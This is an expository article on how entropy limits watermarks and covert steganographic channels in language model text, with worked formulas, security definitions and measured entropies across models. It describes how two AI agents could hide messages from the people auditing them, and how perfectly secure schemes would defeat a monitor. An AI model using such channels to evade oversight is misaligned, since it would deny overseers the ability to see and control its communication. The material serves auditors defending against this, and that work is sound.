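# Entropy limits on watermarks and covert channels in language model output

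## Entropy, watermarks and covert channels

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at many points several continuations would serve equally well. The choice among them can carry information. A company that runs a model can steer these choices with a secret key, leaving a watermark that lets software with the key later recognise the text as machine-made. Two AI agents (programs in which a language model acts and exchanges messages with little human supervision) could steer the same choices to create a covert channel, through which they communicate without the people monitoring them noticing. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

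A company's watermark and agents' covert messages both depend on a choice of wordings, so neither can be embedded when only one wording is possible. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures this freedom of choice in bits and therefore limits how much anyone could hide in the text. Whoever runs a system of agents may want enough entropy for a watermark to work but too little for the agents to exchange much unseen.

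### How a model chooses its words

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, about four characters long on average. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token at random according to their probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

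A program can also always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same text every time from the same model and context. The text tends to be generic and repetitive. Drawing from all possible tokens without restriction sometimes produces strange sentences, because each rare token is improbable but there are so many of them that one is drawn fairly often.

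The temperature, written τ, controls where decoding falls between these extremes. The program divides every score by τ before applying softmax. In the four-word case, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the word "all" a probability of 0.95. As τ approaches 0, drawing turns into greedy decoding. A related setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability.

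Operators of commercial models cannot always adjust temperature and top-p. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets either to a non-default value, as Opus 4.7 did. Google ignores both settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error in later models when a request includes them.

The randomness in the draw usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed and the same probabilities should give the same tokens, but commercial services don't guarantee this. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* states that a fixed seed reproduces output only on a best-effort basis, and that output can vary slightly even at temperature 0.

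Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces variation in output at temperature 0 to server load. The company asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A busier server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The resulting tiny difference in a sum can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs. Once the engineers made the calculations independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 texts were identical.

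### Entropy and surprisal

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and so has tails. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits and tails one of 3.32. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The average is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits for the biased one. A language model that gives one next token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 also has an entropy of 0.47 bits at that step. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when N outcomes are equally likely. The four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.75 bits, out of a possible 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 1.34 bits, and lowering it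 to 0.1 reduces it to 0.28. The 992-to-8 split over Feynman's birthplace has an entropy of 0.07 bits.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so surprisals add up along the text. The entropy of a response is therefore the sum of the average next-token entropy at each position, which is how *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) computes it. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the entropy rate, h. Even if every token is 90% predictable, at 0.47 bits each, a hundred tokens make 47 bits. Such a text is roughly as hard to predict as a pick from 2⁴⁷ (about 10¹⁴) equally likely texts.

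Entropy is an average over all the texts the model might have written, but a watermark detector receives only one of them. Guarantees about watermarks therefore often refer to the surprisal of that text, also called its empirical entropy. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), following earlier work by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, defines this as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, given the prompt, begins its answer with exactly this text. Even an open-ended prompt can yield a text with low surprisal if the model happens to sample likely tokens.

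Entropy also depends on who is guessing. Someone who knows the model and everything in its context, but not the random draws, faces only the *sampling entropy*. Someone who sees the visible prompt, but not what the sending agent privately knows, faces the *observer's entropy*, which can be larger. For example, an agent at temperature 0 might have a confidential yes-or-no answer in its context and open its message with one greeting for yes and another for no. The sampling entropy is zero because the context fixes every token, but for a monitor who thinks both answers are equally likely, the greeting has one bit of entropy. A covert message can use all of the observer's entropy, whereas a watermark that replaces the sampler's random numbers needs sampling entropy.

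### Why a predictable text can hide nothing

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden message M and a visible text Y,

I(M; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | M)

where H(Y) is the observer's entropy of the text and H(Y | M) is what remains of it for someone who already knows the hidden message. The remainder cannot be negative, so the text can hold no more information about the message than its own entropy. If only one text is possible, H(Y) is zero, and the recipient reads the same words whatever the sender wanted to say. A secret key shared in advance does not raise the ceiling, because knowing the key can only lower the uncertainty about the text, on average.

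The sender could of course write something other than the predictable text. That creates entropy where there was none, but a monitor who knows what to expect can notice the departure. KL divergence, also known as relative entropy, measures how large a departure is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence is the average extra surprisal of an observer who expects texts from the distribution Q when they come from P. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. An observer who expects a fair coin but watches the 0.9-to-0.1 coin gets an average of 0.53 bits of extra surprisal per toss. Swapping the two coins gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It adds up over independent tokens. A bias of 0.01 bits per token is too small to detect in a sentence, but over 1,000 tokens it comes to 10 bits, which is ample for a good statistical test.

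### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented the standard setting for questions about hidden messages in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two accomplices are in widely separated cells and can communicate only through messages that the warden's trustees carry. The warden suspects an escape plan and allows the messages only because he can read them in full. He also hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept these terms and must plan their escape through messages that he reads.

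Simmons's solution already limited how many bits the prisoners could hide. Because they feared forgeries, the warden let them attach authentication bits, which prove that a message is genuine. As Simmons later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, prisoners with r authentication bits could use some smaller number ℓ as a covert channel and keep r − ℓ bits of protection against forgery. The open part of the message did not change. With 20 authentication bits, for example, hiding 5 would raise a blind forger's chance of success from about one in a million to about one in 33,000.

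Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, distinguish a passive warden, who only reads messages, from an active one, who also changes them to stop secrets from getting through. They cite postal censors in the Second World War, who crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. In a system of language model agents, the sender and the recipient are agents, and the warden is whoever audits their traffic. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) use this correspondence in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* and call the warden the auditor.

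### Two definitions of a securely hidden message

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content, so the security of steganography depends on how closely the text resembles ordinary text. In the late 1990s, the cryptographer Christian Cachin measured this resemblance by KL divergence. Let P_C be the distribution of ordinary texts, called cover texts, and P_S the distribution of texts with a hidden message. A scheme is ε-secure if D(P_C‖P_S) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Even with unlimited computing power, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1.

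Perfect security requires an exact imitation of the cover texts. Nobody has an exact model of how people write, and Cachin considers perfect security infeasible for human text. But a computer can calculate the distribution from which a generative model draws its text, as Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* explains. Samuel Sokota, Christian Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues used this to construct schemes that meet Cachin's condition for perfect security. Their result assumes that the sender can access the model's probabilities and control the draw. An agent running on somebody else's server does not automatically have that access and control.

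Hopper and his co-authors replaced the unlimited warden with one who has limited time, and defined security through a game. The warden may draw as many samples of ordinary traffic as he has time for. He then queries a second source, which returns either texts that hide messages, including ones he picks himself, or ordinary traffic of the same length. He answers with a single bit, and his advantage is the difference between his probabilities of answering 1 in the two cases. A scheme is secure if no warden within set limits of time and queries has an advantage above a small ε. The definition of a scheme also requires that the recipient recover the hidden message with a probability of at least two thirds, which error correction can raise.

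Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The proof also requires every block of traffic, whatever came before it, to have a minimum entropy above one bit. Minimum entropy depends only on the most probable outcome, so no continuation of a block can have a probability of a half or more. The four-word example passes, with about 1.2 bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 fails, with 0.15 bits, but a block of seven such tokens passes because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The proof further assumes a source of ordinary traffic that the sender can sample repeatedly from the same starting point. Hopper and colleagues concede that people are bad at this, but language models do it easily.

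For an auditor, the weak point of both definitions is that they require a comparison with ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues argue that no such baseline is available for the written reasoning of language models, because collecting harmless samples would require already knowing which samples hide something. What counts as normal also varies from model to model. They propose comparing what a message enables its recipient to do against what it enables a trusted model to do without the code.

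### Watermark and covert message compared

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, build both a watermark and a steganographic scheme by replacing some of the model's random numbers with an encoded message that looks random to anyone without the key. The watermark encodes only the message "1", to show that the mark is present, while the steganographic scheme encodes a longer message.

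A plain watermark is a hidden message of about one bit, indicating whether a text is marked. If half of the texts in circulation are marked, a perfect detector provides exactly one bit of information per text on average. If one in ten is marked, it provides 0.47 bits. Cryptographers call such watermarks "zero-bit" because the sender has only one message to choose from, and log₂ 1 is zero. Detecting the mark reliably requires many bits of entropy in the text, because the detector must almost never mistake unmarked text for marked.

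| | Watermark | Covert message |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The provider, and anyone it allows to run the detector | The sender and the recipient |
| Who should find the signal | The provider or a checker; the public may know that it exists | The recipient alone |
| Payload | About one bit, or more to name a user | As much as the text allows |
| Must it survive editing? | Yes, since users shorten and rewrite text | Only if somebody alters messages on the way |
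| Must it be undetectable without the key? | Useful, but not always necessary | Yes |

Watermarks and covert channels differ in payload only by degree. A provider needs about 20 bits to identify which of a million users obtained a text, and a watermark carrying those bits is already a short secret message about the user. Schroeder de Witt told Quanta Magazine that the new schemes could hide far more, about 225 kilobytes (1.8 million bits), in a 30-second machine-generated voicemail.

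The need for undetectability separates steganography from watermarking more clearly. Christ and Gunn consider it imperative for steganography, because a hidden message fails if it arouses suspicion. A watermark may change the text noticeably as long as the quality stays high. They still require their watermark to be undetectable, because nobody can measure quality in every use of a model, and a change that no efficient test can detect cannot noticeably lower any efficiently computable quality score. An auditor without the keys therefore has no efficient statistical test that can distinguish text with such a watermark, or text with a securely hidden message, from the model's ordinary output.

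## Measuring the entropy of a model's output

Operators estimate the entropy of a model's output from a sample, because the number of possible replies multiplies with each token and is too large to sum over. They take prompts from the traffic their system will see, have the model answer each one several times at its production settings, and record the next-token probabilities at every position. At each position, they calculate the entropy of the whole next-token distribution and the surprisal of the sampled token. Summing either quantity along each reply and averaging over replies gives an estimate of the response's entropy, from which the entropy rate follows.

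*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* estimates the entropy of each prompt's output from the first 100 tokens of four replies, then sorts the prompts by that estimate. Sorting shows large differences between prompts that an average hides. For example, "Where is Mount Whitney?" leaves a model much less freedom than a request for a haiku about a Californian trail. A system with high average entropy may have many prompts whose answers can't hold a watermark, and a few whose answers can hold a long covert message. An operator should therefore report the spread across prompts along with the mean.

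Positions within a reply differ just as much. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the next-token entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in its own chat replies and found a median of 0.02 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Half of the positions therefore had less than 0.03 bits of entropy, and most of the entropy came from a minority of tokens.

The replies must come from the model under test. When the same Llama model read ordinary web text, its median entropy was 1.74 nats, or 2.5 bits. Some of that gap remained when the texts were of the same kind. G. and Lindsey gave five models each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Among models of about 70 billion parameters, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. Entropy was also lower when the text was in the assistant's turn than in the user's turn. Scoring an existing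 collection of texts, or leaving out the chat format, would therefore overstate the entropy of a deployed model's output.

The calculations above measure sampling entropy because they treat the model's full context as known. To bound the observer's entropy, an auditor can score the same replies with a model given only the visible prompt. The average surprisal equals the observer's entropy plus the KL divergence between the true distribution of messages and the scoring model's distribution. Since the divergence is never negative, the average surprisal is an upper bound on the observer's entropy. If a closed model's provider does not release probabilities, an auditor can use an open-weight model as the scorer, but the bound can be loose. In *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), the written reasoning of QwQ-32B had a mean entropy of 1.27 bits for most tokens when calculated from its own probabilities,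 and 1.98 bits when calculated from a related model's.

### Errors in small samples

Summing the full next-token entropies gives a steadier estimate than summing the surprisals of the sampled tokens. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits at each step, whichever token is sampled. The surprisal depends on the sampled token, and its total over 100 tokens varies around 47 bits with a standard deviation of 9.5. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proved for KL divergence that replacing the sampled value at each step with its exact average leaves the estimate correct on average and never makes it noisier. The same argument applies to entropy, and Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use an entropy estimator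 of this type because plain sampling was too noisy for their purpose.

Surprisal is easier to compute than entropy because it needs only one probability per token, not probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In long texts, average surprisal and average entropy converge. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that the noise in the surprisal of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens. They recommend exact entropies for outputs shorter than a threshold between 20 and 50 tokens, and surprisal for longer outputs.

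The plug-in estimator doesn't need the model's probabilities. It counts how often each distinct reply appears in a sample and puts those frequencies into the entropy formula. The estimate is far too low when the sample misses most of the possible replies, because the formula treats unseen replies as impossible. With n sampled replies, it can't exceed log₂ n bits, which it reaches when all the replies differ. A thousand replies to one prompt therefore give an estimate of at most about 10 bits, even if the true entropy is 47 or 470 bits.

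*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports this shortfall in practice. The study counted distinct meanings rather than wordings, which makes entropy far easier to estimate, but the plug-in estimate from ten replies was still lower than a reference that used 100 replies and the model's probabilities. Under a common assumption about how frequencies fall off, ten replies will probably miss at least one meaning if more than four are possible. The number of meanings that appear only once indicates how much is missing. If three of ten replies have a meaning that no other reply shares, the meanings in the sample probably account for about 70% of the probability. A correction based on this idea reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and roughly halved it for Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions.

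Even when the probabilities are available, a small sample will usually underestimate the entropy, though this problem is milder. A probability-based estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but any one small sample will usually miss the rare continuations that lead into very unpredictable text. Yang and colleagues saw their estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct keep rising as they went from 4 samples to 64, and they advise treating their absolute figures as lower bounds.

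### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues express the entropy rate as a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The branching factor is 2ʰ, where h is the entropy per token in bits. A branching factor of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token, and a factor of 1 corresponds to 0 bits, when only one next token is possible at each step.

They mainly compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They sampled 50 replies per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing that avoids a list of banned words, and continuing random strings.

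Base models had branching factors two to five times as high as those of their aligned versions, so alignment removed between 1 and 2.3 bits of entropy per token. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where alignment could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. If those rates held for a hundred tokens, the base model's output would have 360 bits of entropy and the aligned model's would have 26. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The top-p cut-off is another reason to treat the absolute values as underestimates.

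The branching factor also tended to decline during a reply in both base and aligned models, even after random strings, which have no topic. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's reply with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at that point and then generally fell again. A model's own words thus make its next words more predictable, and unexpected text temporarily reverses this effect.

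In one of the study's test scenarios, a warehouse robot is carrying a fragile package along a planned route. The model's next step had higher entropy after a message that a cart had blocked the corridor than after a message that all was going well. The increase was smaller for heavily aligned models, in some cases close to zero. Agents often receive unexpected messages, so an operator who measures entropy only on runs that go to plan will probably underestimate it.

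Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, tracked entropy across conversations between agents. With two small Qwen3 models working on mathematics problems, they found that mean and total entropy dropped sharply from the first round of messages to the second and stayed nearly flat up to the fifth. An audit should therefore report the first round separately. Entropy was also higher on harder problems. The study used open models of at most 8 billion parameters and aimed to predict correct answers, so its results are a better guide to how entropy changes between rounds than to how many bits are available in a larger system.

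Developers align a model in stages, and the stage that lowers entropy most varies between models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. For story writing with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, Yang and colleagues attribute a 42% fall in the branching factor to fine-tuning and a 21% fall to DPO. For the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, at 26% against 15% for fine-tuning. In another openly published series of models, fine-tuning reduced the factor from 4.05 to 2.35 (from 2.0 to 1.2 bits per token), and preference training reduced it only slightly further, to 2.17 (1.1 bits). The direction of the change is more consistent than its size. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), instruction tuning lowered the branching factor in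 all 12 model-task pairings.

Alignment may lower a model's branching factor mostly by steering it toward predictable text that it could already produce. Yang and colleagues let the base version of Llama-3-70B write and had a small aligned model supply a single word wherever the base model was unsure. The base model's branching factor fell quickly, and most of the supplied words came early in the reply.

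Models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer choices per sentence, so comparisons across model families should use bits per character instead of branching factors. An average branching factor also doesn't show how entropy is distributed across tokens. For example, two successive choices between two equally likely tokens have the same average branching factor as one choice among four equally likely tokens followed by a forced token.

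### Differences between tasks

Code is near the low end of the entropy range. After "import numpy as", a model will almost certainly write "np", and Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, put the entropy of that step at 0.048. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports mean entropy per token for seven routines that run on graphics processors. In CUDA, a widely used language, the mean was 0.058 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.101 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. In a compiler notation that the models knew less well, the means were 0.099 and 0.160. Even if these figures are in nats, which are larger than bits, a hundred tokens of gpt-oss-120b's CUDA code have less than 9 bits of entropy on average.

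The total entropy of a factual answer depends on the model and the length of the reply. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) covers four small models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Average entropy per token was 0.124 for a DeepSeek model and 0.678 for a Gemma model, a ratio of about five. The DeepSeek model also wrote shorter answers, averaging 26 tokens to the Gemma model's 133, so the entropy of a whole answer differed by a factor of nearly thirty.

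Longer prose has much more entropy. According to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), an average answer by Llama-2-7B-Chat had 783 bits of entropy on general instructions and 521 bits on algebra problems. The rates per character were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.65 bits. At four characters per token, this is about 2.5 bits per token, far above the 0.26 bits that Yang and colleagues found at the start of aligned models' replies. Yang and colleagues' top-p setting explains some of the difference, and the prompts and the positions measured within the replies also differ. An operator cannot safely assume that a published figure applies to their own system, because the figures for chat models differ by a factor of ten.

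All of these measurements come from open-weight models, because computing exact entropies requires the full next-token probabilities. For agents running on the leading closed models of 2026, the provider would have to take the measurements or supply the probabilities.

### Shannon, collision and minimum entropy

The entropy used so far is Shannon's. Because it is an average, a large number of improbable outcomes can raise it even when one outcome dominates. Suppose an agent opens half of its messages with "Task complete." and otherwise picks one of 1,024 equally likely sentences. Three standard measures give very different answers:

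| Measure | Formula | Value here | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 6 bits | How much could many messages carry on average? |
| Collision (Rényi-2) entropy | −log₂ Σ p² | 2 bits | How often would two independent messages match? |
| Minimum entropy | −log₂ (largest p) | 1 bit | How often would the best single guess be right? |

The stock opening, "Task complete.", has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each of the others has a surprisal of 11 bits. The stock opening appears half the time, so the average surprisal, which is the Shannon entropy, is 6 bits. Two independent messages have the same opening slightly more than a quarter of the time, nearly always because both begin with "Task complete.", so the collision entropy is about 2 bits. Someone who always guesses the stock opening is right half the time, so the minimum entropy is 1 bit. The three values are equal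 only when all possible outcomes are equally likely. Otherwise, Shannon entropy is the highest and minimum entropy is the lowest.

Shannon entropy limits the total amount of information that a long series of messages could hide. It is a poor basis for guarantees about a single message, since half of this agent's openings are the same sentence. Security proofs therefore tend to use min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely message. The proof by Hopper et al. requires more than one bit of min-entropy per block, and the agent's openings narrowly fail that test despite having 6 bits of Shannon entropy.

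Only Shannon entropy can be computed for a whole text by adding up the expected entropy at each token. The minimum entropy of a whole reply is the surprisal of the most probable reply, and finding that reply could take an enormous search. Greedy decoding quickly gives an upper bound, because the most probable reply is at least as probable as the greedy one. Auditors who see only text can estimate collision entropy by counting pairs of identical replies. A sample of 1,000 replies contains about 500,000 pairs, enough to register values up to roughly 19 bits, while the plug-in estimate of Shannon entropy from the same sample cannot exceed about 10 bits.

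### Choice of words and choice of content

A model can vary how it says something or what it says. The distinction matters to a defender because rewriting a message can scramble its wording but has to leave its content alone. If C is the content of a text Y, and the text makes its content clear, the total divides exactly:

H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y | C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about what the text will say, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the wording once the content is known. Token probabilities give only the sum of the two. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" or "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits, all of it about content. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 1.36 bits, but only 0.47 bits are uncertainty about which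 city the model will name, and the other 0.89 bits are uncertainty about wording.

Kuhn and colleagues measure the content part, which they call semantic entropy, by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other, and computing the entropy over the groups. The method suits short answers. For long messages, the plug-in estimator's ceiling is too low, since a hundred samples can yield an estimate of at most 6.6 bits. An auditor who subtracted that estimate from the total would wrongly count the remaining content entropy as wording.

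Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, avoid the grouping step. They computed the surprisal of each clause in 20 spoken stories under Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then computed it again after giving the model a paraphrase of the entire story. Because the paraphrase supplies the content of each clause, the second surprisal measures wording, and the difference between the two measures content. In a boy scout's account of getting cramp while swimming, a cry for help had 25.2 bits in total, of which 14.0 were wording and 11.2 content. Over all the stories, a clause averaged about 40 bits, half wording and half content.

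The method makes visible errors. It gave some clauses negative content and scored a few that people could easily guess at 10 to 12 bits. The even split also may not hold for a model, because the stories were told by people. G. and Lindsey found that, given an open-ended prompt, a chat model's topic is largely determined before it writes the first token, whereas a base model's is not. This suggests that content's share is smaller for chat models, at least in the choice of topic. An auditor could check this by running the paraphrase test on a sample of the agents' own messages.

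## How much text a watermark needs

A single token can't show that a text is watermarked, because anyone might have chosen the same word. Software has to combine evidence from many tokens, and that evidence accumulates faster when the model has more plausible tokens to choose from. The length of text needed to detect a watermark therefore depends largely on the text's sampling entropy. Watermarks can use this entropy either by making certain tokens more probable or by controlling the random draw while leaving the probabilities unchanged.

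### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023. Before each token, the provider's program uses a hash function to turn the preceding tokens and a secret key into a random-looking number, which determines how it divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, applies softmax and draws a token as usual. Software with the key can later rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens without access to the prompt or the model.

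Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A green token that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.07, and a token with a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever its colour.

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a green list on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and 2 added to the scores of green tokens. Under the right key, 62% of the tokens were green, against 25% under any other key. A text of 28 tokens had about 17 green tokens where chance would give 7, an excess of 4.5 standard deviations. Detection was close to certain by that length.

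A green list distorts the output, and its detector tests for that distortion. Let D be the KL divergence per token between marked and ordinary text. KL divergence adds up along the text, so detection with a false-positive rate of 2^(−L) takes roughly L/D tokens. In the GPT-2 test, the green count alone provides 0.44 bits per token, so a false-positive rate of one in a million (L = 20) takes about 45 tokens. Halving D to protect the quality of the text doubles the length needed for detection.

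Green lists are also designed for models that write tokens in order. Diffusion language models fill in positions in a varying order, so the tokens that should determine a green list may not exist yet. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, Kim, An and Han (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how each choice affects neighbouring positions. With a strong mark, they detected the watermark in at least 96% of replies at a 1% false-positive rate, and a language model judge rated the marked text as highly as unmarked text.

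### Keyed random draws

A provider can instead keep every probability as it is and replace the random numbers behind the draw. Averaged over all possible keys, the output then has its ordinary distribution, so the watermark is distortion-free. The best-known example is the Gumbel watermark, also called the exponential watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, gives its steps:

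1. The program hashes the key together with the last few tokens, for example three, to get a seed.
2. From the seed, it generates a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It outputs the token with the largest value of P / (−log U), where P is the model's probability for that token.

The rule gives each token a random waiting time, −log U divided by P, which averages 1/P, and selects the token with the shortest wait. Each token is selected with probability exactly P. If the random numbers U for "all", "the", "your" and "that" after "So long and thanks for" are 0.30, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.90, the values of P / (−log U) are 0.37, 1.48, 0.25 and 0.76. The program outputs "the", which has the highest value and therefore the shortest wait. The word "that" had a higher random number, but its probability of 0.08 was too low for it to be selected.

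To test a text, software with the key recomputes U for each token in it. In unmarked text these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. In marked text they tend to be higher, because a token with a high number is more likely to be chosen. The average is 0.67 if the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, and 0.56 if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. If only one token was possible, it was chosen regardless of its number, so the average is 0.5, as in unmarked text. Aaronson's detector adds up log(1/(1 − U)) over the text and flags the text if the total is too high to be chance. A low total does not show that a text is unmarked, since marked text with little entropy also produces one. Lattimore's version of the detector therefore returns either "watermarked" or "unknown".

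A watermark that seeds its random numbers from the three preceding tokens repeats those numbers whenever the same tokens recur, so the model tends to continue in the same way. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, found the resulting bias clearly noticeable for prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies." They instead used a long secret sequence of random numbers and started each reply at a random point in it. Their detector searches for the stretch of the sequence that best fits the text, allowing for inserted and deleted words. With two base models, they could detect the watermark from 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. The search takes longer as the secret sequence grows.

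Kuditipudi and colleagues got much weaker results with Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. The median reply was about 100 tokens long, yet only around a quarter of the replies were detectable at a false-positive rate of 1%. They attribute this to the lower entropy of the replies.

SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that Google has used in its Gemini chatbot, chooses each token by a tournament. In principle, the program draws many candidates from the model's ordinary distribution and pairs them off. The key gives every token in the vocabulary a random bit, and the candidate with the higher bit wins, with ties broken at random. Winners advance to further rounds with new bits until one token remains. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, used 15 rounds when they compared SynthID-Text with other watermarks. The detector checks whether the tokens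 in a text have high bits more often than expected by chance.

When both candidates in a pair are the same token, the tournament cannot choose between them. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the candidates differ only 18% of the time, and the average bit of a first-round winner is 0.545 instead of 0.5. With two equally likely tokens, the average is 0.625. The gain in each round therefore depends on how often two independent draws match, which collision entropy measures.

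### Undetectable watermarks

A distortion-free draw hides the mark in a single text, but someone who collects many texts may notice that the random numbers repeat. Christ, Gunn and Zamir set the stricter condition that no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the ordinary one without the key, however often the tester queries it. Their scheme divides the text into blocks and uses each block to seed the draws in the next. A block ends only when its surprisal is high enough that the same block, and therefore the same seed, will almost never occur again. Blocks are therefore longer in predictable text.

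The scheme's proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, and the scheme works even when the entropy per token is very low. But changing a single token in a block destroys the seed for the next block. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the mark can be recovered only if large blocks of text stay unchanged.

Christ and Gunn made undetectable marks more robust by producing their random-looking message with an error-correcting code, which they call a pseudorandom code. Suppose the model writes bits instead of tokens. At each step, the program matches the next bit of the codeword as often as it can without changing the overall probabilities. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, it outputs the codeword bit. If the model gives 1 a probability of only 0.1, the program outputs 0 whenever the codeword bit is 0, and outputs 1 a fifth of the time when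 the codeword bit is 1. Half of the codeword bits are 1, so the overall probability of outputting 1 is still 0.1, but the output matches the codeword only 60% of the time. Low entropy therefore acts as noise, which the code has to correct along with any later edits.

### Why a deterministic text cannot carry the mark

Suppose a model outputs one text with probability 1. A distortion-free watermark must leave that probability unchanged, so the marked model also outputs this text every time, whatever the key. If a person types the same text, the detector receives the same words and the same key, so it flags the model's text exactly as often as the person's. A detector with a false-positive rate of at most α therefore detects at most a fraction α of the marked texts.

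A similar argument applies when several texts are possible. The detector may flag any given text x under at most a fraction α of the keys, because someone without the key might have written x. The model writes x with probability P(x). The probability that the model writes x and the detector flags it therefore cannot exceed P(x) or α, whichever is smaller. Adding up over all texts gives the lowest possible miss rate:

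miss rate ≥ Σ max(P(x) − α, 0)

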